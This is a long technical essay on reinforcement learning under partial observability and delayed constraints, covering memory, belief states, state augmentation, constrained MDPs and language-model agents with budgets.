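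The junction looks the same in every run, so a policy without memory turns the same way, or with the same odds, whatever the cue was. It finds the right goal half the time. An agent that remembers one bit, "up" or "down", finds it every time.

The longest version has 1,500 steps and four actions, which makes about 10^903 possible action sequences. Only one of them earns the full reward in each run, but a short rule produces it. The agent goes right until the junction, then turns according to the bit. If the state includes both the bit and the agent's position, the current state is again enough to choose the action, and there are only about 3,000 states.

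### How much a policy without memory can lose

An agent without memory loses half its reward in the T-maze, but the loss can be much larger. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that an agent can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward when it cannot tell just two states apart. In their example, the agent has two actions: A, which is right in one state, and B, which is right in the other. The right action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action earns −R and leaves the agent where it was.

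Suppose R is 1 and each step of delay makes a payoff count for 10 percent less. These are the totals over an endless run:

| Policy | First action right | First action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate A and B | 10 | 8 |
| Choose at random each time | 1 on average | −1 on average |
| Always take the same action | −8 | −10 |

An agent that sees the state always earns 10. If R were 1,000, all the gaps would be 1,000 times as large.

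If the agent could see the state, some deterministic policy without memory would do at least as well as any other policy. Here, as Singh and colleagues point out, every such policy does worse than choosing actions at random. Alternating between actions does far better than either, and the agent only has to remember its last action to do it.

Finding the best memoryless policy is also hard. Michael Littman proved in 1994 that it is NP-hard, as *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports, so no known method is fast in every case. Backward induction doesn't work, because it chooses an action for each state separately, and now one action has to suit every state that looks the same to the agent. Giving the agent a fixed amount of memory doesn't remove the difficulty. *My Brain is Full* explains that a policy with k memory states is a memoryless policy for a larger problem, in which each state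 combines an original state with the contents of the memory. The same complexity results therefore apply.

These are worst cases. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks. The grid with the goal in the corner is one example.

Aliasing can also cause a training method to learn the wrong values. In another example from Singh and colleagues, two observations both lead to the same third observation with no immediate payoff, but only one of the two reliably leads to a later payoff of 2. One-step updates, which estimate each observation's value from the estimate for the next one, give both the same value because their immediate payoffs and next observations are the same. Averaging the payoffs of complete runs gives the right values. One-step updates can therefore be wrong even if the agent has unlimited data and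 the estimates don't accumulate errors.

### A lock that hides its state

The worst case is a task whose observations carry no useful information until the end. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) describes a combination lock with only four states, two good and two bad. The agent starts in one of them at random. From a good state, one action at each step leads to a good state, and all the others lead to a bad state. The agent can never leave the bad states. At each step before the last, it sees one of two random symbols, unrelated to whether the state is good or bad. The last observation reveals whether the agent ended in a good state, and it receives a reward only then.

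The best policy is to enter the correct combination whatever symbols the agent observes. Responding to the observations doesn't help, so the closed-loop policy becomes an open-loop plan. The learner also can't tell which part of a failed attempt was wrong, so it has to treat each of the A^(H−1) combinations as a separate option. Jin and colleagues prove that the number of attempts must grow in proportion to A^(H−1).

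Pressing two buttons 20 times can produce about a million different sequences, while the agent that could see its position in the lock needed at most 21 attempts. The hidden lock has fewer states than the visible one, so having few states doesn't make a task easy to learn if the agent's observations don't distinguish them.

Internal search wouldn't open the lock. An agent that doesn't know the combination can't evaluate candidates internally, so it has to try them on the lock. Once it knows the combination, it can repeat it from memory. The number of tries needed to learn the combination grows exponentially with its length, which seems to help the novelty argument, but an agent that searches internally needs that many tries too.

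Occasional glimpses of the state help only if they are frequent enough. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) describes a lock that shows an informative observation with a small probability α at each step before the last. If α is one in a million and there are 20 steps, the agent has about a 62 percent chance of seeing no informative observations in 25,000 attempts. Unless it guesses the combination by luck, it needs at least on the order of 1/(αH) attempts, where H is the number of steps.

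Jin and colleagues also give a condition that rules out such locks. There must be at least as many kinds of observation as states, and each state must produce a mix of observations that no combination of the other states' mixes can reproduce. The hidden lock violates this condition because its good and bad states produce the same mix until the end. When the condition holds, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the horizon and the numbers of states, actions and observations. States with nearly identical mixes still take many samples to tell apart.

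### Replacing the state with a belief

An agent can recover the Markov property by treating its own uncertainty as the state. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström developed this approach in 1965, and Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra set it out for AI researchers in 1998. The agent keeps a belief state b, where b(s) is the probability that it is in state s given its history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

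b′(s′) = P(o | s′) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over all previous states s. The sum predicts how likely the agent was to arrive in s′, and P(o | s′) adjusts this prediction for how well s′ explains the observation. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the cue in the T-maze is missing, but the corridor contains signs that each point to the right goal 80 percent of the time, independently of one another. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in each goal. After a sign that points up, its belief in the upper goal is

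(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

A second "up" sign raises the agent's belief to 0.94. If the second sign points down instead, the belief returns to 0.5. The belief depends only on the difference between the number of "up" and "down" signs, so after 1,000 signs there are about 10^301 possible histories but only 1,001 possible beliefs.

Nothing else in the history can improve the agent's predictions, so the belief is a complete state. The reply then works as before, with a policy that maps beliefs to actions. Such a policy can include actions taken only to gather information. If the agent at the junction could walk back to read another sign, a good policy might send it back at a belief of 0.5, but not at 0.99.

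However, the new problem is harder to solve than the old one. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore note in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* that the standard methods for Markov decision processes are difficult to use because beliefs vary continuously. On the 10 by 10 grid, a belief consists of 100 probabilities, and for a situation described by 30 yes-or-no facts it can consist of more than a billion. Jin and colleagues report that computing an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete even when the agent knows all the probabilities of the environment. Computer scientists widely believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, so although a good policy exists, computing it may be infeasible.

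### When a short memory is enough

In many tasks, the last few observations reveal everything a single one leaves out. One camera image may show where a robot is but not how fast it is moving, while two images in a row show both. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) calls a task m-step decodable if the last m observations and the actions between them determine the hidden state.

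The simplest approach is to treat each such combination of recent observations and actions as a single state, called a megastate. With O possible observations, there are at most O^m × A^(m−1) megastates. Nine observations, four actions and m = 3 give 11,664. Megastates have the Markov property, so any learning method for fully observed tasks will work on them.

This approach is impractical for camera images, because O is far too large. Efroni and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm, whose data requirements don't depend on O. It keeps a set of value functions that fit the data so far and acts on the most optimistic of them. To collect data about a given step, it switches to random actions for the last m steps. Any particular sequence of m actions then comes up with probability 1/A^m, which multiplies the number of samples needed by A^m. The other factors include the number of hidden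 states and a polynomial in H.

With four actions, A^m is 16 for a two-step memory, while A^H is about 1.6 × 10^60 for a 100-step task. Efroni and colleagues also prove that the factor A^m is unavoidable in some tasks, using a construction related to the hidden lock. Their algorithm needs a suitable class of candidate value functions that includes the right one, so the result describes what a learner can do with good prior assumptions about the task.

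An agent can also represent its situation by its predictions instead of its memories. It keeps the probabilities of what it would observe if it took each of several short action sequences. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) shows that predictions about the next m steps are enough for m-step decodable tasks.

In the T-maze, the cue appears only at the start, so a 1,500-step maze has m = 1,500, and A^m is as large as the number of action sequences. Yet the agent only has to remember one bit. The bound depends on how long ago the agent saw something, not on how much it has to remember. To get by with a small memory, the agent must learn which observations to keep.

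### New environments as hidden information

An agent can face hidden information even when it sees the full state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can follow a map of the zoo, or look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95 percent of the time. In its training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so the map is the better choice. In a new zoo, the map still shows the right enclosure, but the robot may misread it. If it reads fewer than 95 percent of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows, even though this was the worse choice in every training zoo.

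The map shows where the otters are, but the robot's training doesn't settle what the map means. Let D be the training data and P(M | D) the probability that M is the true environment given D. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the agent's expected performance in testing is the same as in a process that picks an environment M from this distribution, hides the choice from the agent, and keeps M for the whole run. They call this process an epistemic POMDP. The proof assumes that the agent's initial probabilities were right. What happens during the run is evidence about M, so the best policy generally uses the history, even if every possible M has an optimal policy that doesn't.

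The problem appeared in an experiment where an agent had to label a picture of a piece of clothing. Each wrong guess lost the agent 1 point, and it then guessed again for the same picture. The picture determines the label, so in principle the task is fully observed. A standard method trained a network that always gave the same answer to the same picture. If its first guess for a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until the run ended. A version that went on to its second choice, then its third, did better on new pictures, although both versions did equally well in training.

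Suppose a picture has an 80 percent probability of being labeled "shirt" and a 20 percent probability of being labeled "coat". An agent that remembers its last guess says "shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat", so it makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory that always says "shirt" gets stuck whenever the answer is "coat", which happens one time in five. It can avoid getting stuck by guessing at random, and it does best when it chooses each label in proportion to the square root of that label's probability. It then says "shirt" two thirds of the time and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average, four times as many as the agent with memory.

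Ghosh and colleagues also tested a training method based on this idea, called LEEP, on four video games with 200 training levels each. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalises them for disagreeing. It then combines them into a policy that gives some weight to any action that at least one of them favours. On new levels, LEEP did better than a standard method in three games and about equally well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, the standard method did worse on new levels at the end of training than at the start.

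The policies in LEEP have no memory, so these results support hedging against uncertainty but do not test whether memory helps. They still point to a weakness in the reply. A table of arrows that is perfect for every grid an agent has trained on can send it into the same wall repeatedly on a new grid, while an agent that remembered the first bump could try another way.

### Remembering a cue and learning to look for it

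An agent may fail at a long task because it can't remember something it saw, or because it never learned that an early action would matter later. The second problem is one of credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to a later reward. Ni and colleagues measure the two difficulties separately. A policy's memory length is the number of recent observations that affect its action. A task's credit-assignment length is the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more reward than every worse one, measured in the situation where this takes longest among those the best policy encounters.

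To separate them, Ni and colleagues built a second maze, the Active T-Maze, in which the cue lies one step to the left of the start. The agent now has to go left before it turns round and walks to the junction. Going left earns nothing at first and pays off only at the final turn. Other tasks combine the two lengths differently:

| Task | Memory length | Credit-assignment length |
|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | the whole run | 1 step |
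| Active T-Maze | the whole run | the whole run |
| Deciding at the start whether to take an umbrella, with the result at the end | 1 observation | the whole run |
| Controlling a simulated robot whose velocities are hidden | 2 observations | short |

A state-conditioned policy is enough for the umbrella task, but long delays may still make that policy hard to learn. This difficulty is separate from the problem of missing information.

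Ni and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on the mazes. The transformer can look back at the whole history, while the LSTM condenses it into a fixed-size memory. In the Passive T-Maze, the transformer succeeded at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM began to fail at 250, where it did worse than a policy that ignores the cue. In the Active T-Maze, both failed at 250 steps.

The transformer succeeded in the passive version of the T-Maze, so its memory was good enough for the Active T-Maze. Judging by its scores, it reached the junction but had apparently not learned that the first step to the left was worthwhile. Adding layers helped with delays of up to about 100 steps but not longer ones. These were small networks with at most four layers, so a limit of 250 steps may not apply to much larger systems.

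Success with the cue in the T-maze also didn't carry over fully to a harder task with images, where the agent had to remember a colour while collecting apples for other rewards. At long delays, the transformer did only slightly better than the LSTM, and both stayed close to the one-third success rate of a policy without memory.

### From inference to search

The policy that solves the Active T-Maze is very simple: go left, remember the cue, go right, and turn. Failure to learn it is a training problem, and a network that has learned it doesn't need to compare routes. The same is true of the agent that counts signs. Updating a belief means calculating one set of probabilities from another, an inference that doesn't require comparing possible actions.

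An agent that tries one label after another for a picture is searching in the everyday sense, but it searches by acting in the environment and loses a point for each failed attempt. It can follow a short rule of giving the most likely label that hasn't already failed. The resulting sequence of attempts may be long and entirely new, even if the agent never compares future consequences internally.

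Search can still be useful. If an agent had a map of the Active T-Maze, it could simulate a detour to the cue and find that it increases the expected reward, even if it had never learned this from rewards. Its designers could also work out the detour in advance by backward induction over beliefs, and the agent would then take it without simulating anything. But there are usually far too many beliefs to plan for one by one, so without a learnable rule that covers them, the agent may still have to search.

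## When early choices are constrained by what comes later

A delayed constraint is a requirement that early actions can make impossible to meet, although the failure shows only later. A traveller who spends too much in the first city can't pay for the journey home. A decorator who papers a wall before it is rewired will have to tear the paper down. Tasks like these seem to favour the novelty argument, because the agent apparently has to look ahead before it acts.

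The traveller and the decorator have different problems, though. The traveller's state may leave out how much money has been spent. State augmentation fixes this by adding that amount to the state, which makes the current state sufficient again but increases the number of states. The decorator can see the whole room, so there is no missing fact to add. The decorator instead has to predict, from the room's current state, how papering the wall will affect a later job.

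### Remembering which cities are done

The travelling-salesman problem shows how much work augmenting the state can save and how many states it can add. A salesperson must find the shortest tour that starts at home, visits every other city once and returns. The current city alone isn't a complete state, because it doesn't show which cities are left to visit. But the order of the earlier visits doesn't affect the rest of the tour, so the set of visited cities and the current city together form a complete state.

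Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp used this in 1962 to find shortest tours without trying every order. Let V(U, c) be the length of the shortest way to finish the tour from city c once the salesperson has visited the set U. Then

V(U, c) = min over w not in U of [d(c, w) + V(U ∪ {w}, w)],

where d(c, w) is the distance from c to w. When no cities remain, V is the distance home. This is backward induction again, with a larger state.

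With 20 cities and a fixed start, there are 19! possible orders but only 19 × 2^18 = 4,980,736 pairs of visited set and current city. Filling in the table takes about 45 million additions. A single pair with ten visited cities can be reached in 9! = 362,880 different orders.

| Cities | Orders | Pairs of visited set and current city |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 362,880 | 2,304 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10^17 | about 5 million |
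| 40 | 2.0 × 10^46 | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| 60 | 1.4 × 10^80 | 1.7 × 10^19 |

At 60 cities the saving is far greater than at 20, but the table is useless. Even at one byte per entry it would fill 17 billion gigabytes. Augmentation has moved the explosion from the sequences into the states, where every extra city slightly more than doubles the count. Stoian (2024), in *TSP Escapes the $O(2^n n^2)$ Curse*, notes that the method's running time had stood for sixty years. His own version is faster, but the factor of 2^n remains. If the map has a large group of cities with no direct roads between them, the table can leave out some of the visited sets, as *Traveling Salesman Problem on Graphs with Proportional Independent Set* (2026) shows. (Specialised programs solve much larger tours exactly, but they do so by searching and ruling out most of the possibilities, not by filling in this table.)

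The salesperson could also follow a short rule that needs no table, such as "Go to the nearest city not yet visited." Suppose the cities lie on one straight road, 1 and 5 kilometres east of home and 2 and 10 kilometres west of it. Under this rule, the salesperson goes back and forth past home, and the round trip is 36 kilometres. Visiting everything to the east and then everything to the west takes 30. Both rules use only the current state, and on a straight road the better one is just as short to write down. On an ordinary map, nobody knows a quick rule that always finds the shortest tour.

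### Budgets and reward machines

Remembering most facts adds far fewer states than remembering a visited set. A single budget multiplies the number of states only by its number of levels. If the agent on the 10 by 10 grid has a battery with 50 units of charge, the 51 possible charge levels give 5,100 states. Three separate budgets of 50 units would give about 13 million, because their levels multiply.

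The number of states an agent needs depends on how many different pasts it has to tell apart. Suppose a laboratory agent can choose from 20 tests. It needs 21 states if only the number of tests it has run matters, but 2^20, or about a million, if it matters which ones.

Sometimes the reward depends on what happened earlier, as when a robot is rewarded for entering an office only if it has already picked up coffee. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes such tasks using a small machine with a fixed number of internal states. Events in the environment move the machine from one state to another, and its current state determines which rewards the agent gets.

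For the coffee task, the machine has two working states, "no coffee yet" and "has coffee". Picking up coffee moves it from the first to the second. Reaching the office in the second state earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, while stepping on one of the building's decorations ends the task with no reward. The reward for entering the office depends on the machine's state as well as the robot's position. On a floor with 100 cells, the augmented task has 200 working states.

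*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a reward machine as just enough memory to make the reward Markovian. (The original machines can't represent noisy rewards, so the paper replaces their fixed rewards with probability distributions.) Because a reward machine has a fixed number of states, it can count visits only up to a maximum, using one state per count. It could reward a salesperson for visiting 19 cities, but it would need 2^19 = 524,288 states to track which ones had been visited.

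Augmentation doesn't have to multiply the experience needed by the number of machine states. Suppose the robot walks into the office without coffee and gets nothing. The learner knows the machine's rules, so it can work out that the same step would have earned 1 with coffee, and learn from both cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this method to turn every recorded step into one training example for each machine state. The method works because carrying coffee doesn't change how the robot moves.

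### Limits on average and limits in every run

A constrained Markov decision process is a decision problem with a reward and a cap on the total of some other quantity. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the usual reference. The theorem that some deterministic Markov policy is as good as any other rule doesn't hold here, because a cap on the total makes choices that the theorem treats separately depend on one another.

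Suppose a courier makes one delivery a day and is in the same state every morning. The fast road earns 10 but has a toll of 4, while the slow road earns 4 and is free. Tolls may average at most 2 a day. Always taking the fast road breaks the limit, and always taking the slow road earns only 4. A courier who tosses a coin each morning earns 7 on average and pays an average toll of 2. Alternating between the roads gives the same averages without chance, but the courier has to remember which road came last.

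The coin doesn't help if the limit has to hold in every run. Suppose the toll is now 4 or 0 with equal probability. The courier learns it only after choosing the road, and has 4 to spend over two deliveries.

| Policy for two deliveries | Average earnings | Average tolls | Chance of overspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the fast road | 20 | 4 | 25% |
| Take the fast road on the first day only | 14 | 2 | 0 |
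| Take the fast road whenever the purse holds 4 | 17 | 3 | 0 |

Under the first policy, the courier stays within the limit on average but overspends on one trip in four. Under the third, the courier never overspends and earns more than under the cautious second policy, because the courier can use the money left over after a lucky first day.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply this to reinforcement learning. They add the remaining safety budget z to the state. In their experiments it starts at the full budget d and shrinks by the safety cost l of each action:

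z_(t+1) = z_t − l(s_t, a_t).

Once the remaining budget, z, falls below zero, the agent receives a large penalty at every step. The Bellman equation, the recursion behind backward induction, provably holds when z is added to the state, so the best policy needs only the original state and z. An infinite penalty would guarantee with probability one that the agent stays within budget, provided the task can be done within it. Training has to use a finite penalty, which only approximates this guarantee.

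In one test, an agent had to balance a simulated double pendulum. Two standard methods that enforce the limit on average learned to prioritize the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average was within the limit, but many individual runs exceeded it. The method with the tracked budget performed best overall.

When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the state and kept the penalty, the agent became overcautious. It left much of its budget unused and did considerably worse at the task, like the courier who takes the fast road only on the first day. On a simpler pendulum task, removing the budget hardly mattered. All the runs started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at each step was similar from run to run. An experimenter who tested only the simpler task could easily conclude that the state didn't need to include the budget.

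The method adds a dimension to the state for each constraint, and Sootla and colleagues tested it with only one constraint at a time. In a more complicated navigation task, a few runs still exceeded the limit. A later paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), argues that tracking the budget is also worthwhile when the limit applies only on average.

### Agents that know their budget and overspend

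A state-conditioned policy also has to use the facts in its state. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents their total and remaining budgets in words at every turn. The agents completed requests in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, by writing short programs. The budget limited the number of turns, app calls, or tokens (the pieces of text that a model generates).

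Two Qwen3.5 models without further training made poor use of this information. With a budget of 36 turns, the larger one completed 37 percent of the tasks in time and the smaller one 19 percent. Training that rewarded only success on the task helped, but the agents still often exceeded their budgets. The better training schemes that also took this into account produced agents that succeeded within their budgets more often, including with budgets not seen in training. These agents also made more calls per turn when they had fewer turns, about 1.9 with ten turns compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32.

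One scheme gave no reward to any run that went over budget, and another gave −1. Agents trained with the harsher scheme generally kept to the budget more often, but their rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best scheme at each budget, compared with 3.3 for the milder one. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsh penalty may make agents hesitate near the limit. Cutting off training runs at the limit did worse still, averaging 7.6 points below the best scheme. Runs that continue past the limit give agents examples of overspending to learn from.

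An agent that isn't told its remaining budget has to work it out from the record of its actions. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports "constraint drift" in travel-planning agents, which keep to their budgets less reliably as tool results accumulate in their context. To counter this, the paper's system stores the shared constraints in a separate record and enforces them with ordinary code.

### Moves that nobody can take back

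Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. *PACE* (2026) contrasts this with sliding-tile puzzles, where the player can always undo a move.

The positions of the player and the boxes are a complete state, and the player can see them, so remembering earlier moves would not help. Suppose a level has 36 free squares and four identical boxes. There are 58,905 ways to place the boxes and 32 squares left for the player, which makes about 1.9 million states, but there are about 1.6 × 10^60 sequences of 100 moves.

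What the player needs to know is whether a push leaves the puzzle solvable, and some cases are much harder to judge than others:

- A box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A rule that looks only at the squares next to the box can detect this.
- A box against a long wall can only slide along it. If there is no target along that wall, the box is lost, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) notes. Detecting this means looking along the whole wall.
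- A box can be on a target and still be in the way. For example, a box on a target in a doorway may cut off another target in the room behind it. *PushWorld* (2023) calls this a conflict, because the player has reached the goals in the wrong order. Detecting it can require working out how every other box will get to its place.

With the right value function, the player would only have to look one move ahead. Let N(s) be the smallest number of moves needed to solve the puzzle from position s, or infinity if it can't be solved from there. A player who always moves to the position with the lowest N will solve every solvable level in the fewest possible moves.

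So an irreversible move doesn't by itself require search when the agent acts, because N already includes all the looking ahead. However, N still has to be computed. For one level with 1.9 million states, a computer can build a table of N by working backwards from the solved positions, but a new level has different walls and needs a new table. Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, a result that *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits to Joseph Culberson. A fast procedure that computed N exactly for levels of every size would also decide whether each one was solvable, and few computer scientists believe that such a procedure exists. A trained network could still approximate N well on the levels it usually encounters, perhaps through learned patterns, a search inside the network, or both.

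### Working out every response in advance

Engineers have studied this trade-off in model predictive control, where planning handles delayed constraints. A vehicle approaching a wall brakes early because every plan with late braking ends in a collision. But the controller has to solve an optimisation problem each time it acts.

For systems with linear dynamics, linear limits and a quadratic objective, the engineers can do all of this planning beforehand. Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) showed in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* how to calculate the planning controller's rule for choosing an action in each state. The possible states divide into regions, and within each region the action is given by a linear formula.

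A small example shows what such a rule looks like. Suppose a cart is at position x, and a push u between −1 and 1 moves it to x + u. The controller plans one step and wants to keep (x + u)² + u² as small as possible, which balances distance from zero against effort. The best push is then:

| Position | Push |
|---|---|
| x below −2 | 1 |
| x from −2 to 2 | −x/2 |
| x above 2 | −1 |

The table is a fully amortised policy that gives exactly the same actions as solving the problem afresh at every position.

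The difficulty is the number of regions, each of which corresponds to a combination of limits that the best plan reaches. In a plan of ten pushes, each push can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, which makes up to 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. For 20 pushes there are up to about 3.5 billion. Many combinations never occur, but Jiang, Oravec and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control*, confirm that in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of constraints. A longer plan usually has more constraints, so it can make the policy more complex, even though the policy takes only the current state as input.

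Jiang and colleagues report that such controllers are often practical only for problems of modest size. They therefore break a large problem, such as controlling a chain of vehicles connected by springs and dampers, into small parts. They work out a rule for each part in advance, and accept control that falls short of the best possible. (Their controller looks up actions for the parts and then makes them consistent with each other, so it still does some calculation at run time.)

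In *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, Bemporad (2000) expected the technique to be useful for small systems that need very fast responses. Jiang and colleagues observe that solving the optimisation problem at run time often works better for larger systems. This is good evidence for a defender of the novelty argument, because engineers know how to calculate the best state-conditioned policy exactly, yet working out each action when it is needed can still take fewer resources.

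This evidence is limited because listing every region is only one way to represent the policy. *Error-free approximation of explicit linear MPC through lattice piecewise affine expression* (2021) instead builds the policy from a sample of states, and proves that under mild assumptions it matches the exact policy throughout the range of interest. A neural network can also approximate the policy, but Jiang and colleagues warn that one such method guarantees safe behaviour only if the network happens to recover the exact policy.

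### When the scores are wrong

An agent that picks the highest-scoring action depends entirely on what the score measures. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly. The proof takes any state in which the agent scores action a above action b, and constructs an environment where a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward as large as one likes. Keeping several promising sequences instead of one doesn't prevent this if the agent uses the same scores to choose them.

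Wang and colleagues' proof doesn't fully support their conclusion that long tasks require explicit lookahead, because it assumes nothing about how accurate the scores are. If the scores were the true long-run values, the agent would choose b. The result is a reason for caution about scores that measure how plausible a step looks, but it has little bearing on policies that have learned in training what each action leads to.

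Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that lookahead helps when the scores used to choose steps are a poor guide. Language models answered questions by following links through a network of facts, in which a correct path always existed. The researchers included traps, which were first steps that score well but lead to the wrong part of the network. Their method, FLARE, simulates several steps ahead, rates the results, takes one step and plans again.

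| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Several best-scoring sequences | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

These were older models, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, FLARE succeeded 77.8 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for a standard agent without lookahead. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which reasoned in words before acting, reached 77.4 percent. Training can therefore make up almost all the difference without an added planner. This doesn't show that search is unnecessary, because Wang and colleagues say the trained agent's reasoning provides partial lookahead.

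A planner can also be much simpler than one that searches a tree of alternatives. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) enforces limits on paid tools by simulating a single future with a model that predicts what the tools will return. Its method doesn't branch because tool calls can contain any text, so there are too many options to list.

Agents are also slow to notice that a task has become hopeless. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five language models on four kinds of task, including Sokoban, and then asked them at each step how much more budget they would need, or whether success was now impossible. On every task, every model underestimated the amount more often than it overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget was gone.

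Some of that optimism may have been justified. Lin and colleagues count a step as hopeless if the run later failed, but a run can fail because of a mistake the agent has yet to make. With a box in a corner, by contrast, no later move can make the puzzle solvable again. Even so, stopping whenever a model called its task impossible saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

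Results from long tasks with many interacting constraints remain hard to interpret. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), twelve language models ran a simulated startup for a year, and only three consistently ended with more than their starting capital. Early mistakes compounded as the payroll grew, but the models also lacked some information about their clients, so the results don't separate the effects of poor foresight from those of missing information.

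In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents plan multi-day trips within time and budget limits. The best model they tested, GPT-5.2, met all of a traveller's personal requirements in 83.3 percent of cases and passed 88.5 percent of the checks in eight areas such as opening hours and costs, but only 35.0 percent of its plans were entirely correct. Zhang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that agents struggle to combine correct steps into a coherent whole. But if errors in the eight areas and in the personal requirements were independent, one would expect about 31 percent of the plans to be correct (0.885^8 × 0.833). A model that made occasional unrelated mistakes would do about as badly, so the low score alone is weak evidence that agents have particular difficulty with constraints that span the whole task.

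## Language-model agents, whose state is their history

Backward induction saves work because different runs pass through the same states. A language model's state is usually described as its full history, so two runs that diverge never reach the same state again, and conditioning the policy on the state may not save any work.

### As many states as sequences

A language model produces text one token at a time. *From r to Q* (2024) describes this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the same description. There, the reward is zero for every token except the last, whose reward is the grade for the whole response.

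This process has the Markov property because the current text contains everything that came before it. That includes every earlier action, so each sequence of actions leads to its own state. Suppose a language model crosses the 10 by 10 grid by writing down its moves, and its state is the list of moves so far. The 126 shortest routes to the cell five columns east and four rows north of the start then lead to 126 different states. A policy table for 18 moves needs about 23 billion entries instead of 99. No state recurs within a run, because every move makes the list longer.

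Backward induction would have to evaluate every possible text, which takes at least as much computation as evaluating every action sequence. State-action coverage also becomes as hard to achieve as trajectory coverage.

For an agent whose state is its history, the claim that "a policy needs only the current state" means that the next action can depend on everything that has happened. The claim is true of an agent that has memorised complete runs and of one that compares a thousand plans before each action, so it gives no reason to reject the novelty argument.

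### Relying on a summary of the text

The reply regains its content if the model relies only on a compact summary of the text. Let h be the text so far and φ(h) the summary. The condition is

π(a | h) = π(a | φ(h)),

so two texts with the same summary give the same probabilities for the next action. On the grid, φ(h) could be the agent's current cell, which anyone can work out from the list of moves. The agent also has to be able to update the summary from its old value and the latest step. (Belief states and state abstractions are summaries of this kind.)

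*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) uses this idea to model step-by-step reasoning. A problem starts from a value x₀, and a series of rules r₁, …, r_T turns each value into the next. The values come from a small set and represent whatever matters to the task, not the model's wording. When someone adds a column of numbers, for example, the value is the running total, regardless of which numbers produced it.

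We can test whether a model relies on such a summary by deleting or changing the rest of the text and seeing whether its actions get worse.

### A million moves without a history

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, deleted nearly all of the agent's history. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each position allows at most three legal moves, so there could be up to about 10^500,000 sequences of that length, but there are only 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, positions.

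Language models that write out the whole solution to the Tower of Hanoi usually succeed with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, and fail almost completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues instead made a separate call to a model for every move. Each call included the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier moves. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which were both passed to the next call.

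The strategy was also in the prompt:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The calls need the previous move only because this strategy refers to it, a small case of state augmentation.

The model, GPT-4.1 mini, still made mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues dealt with them by voting. They sampled answers for each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right one with probability

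1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

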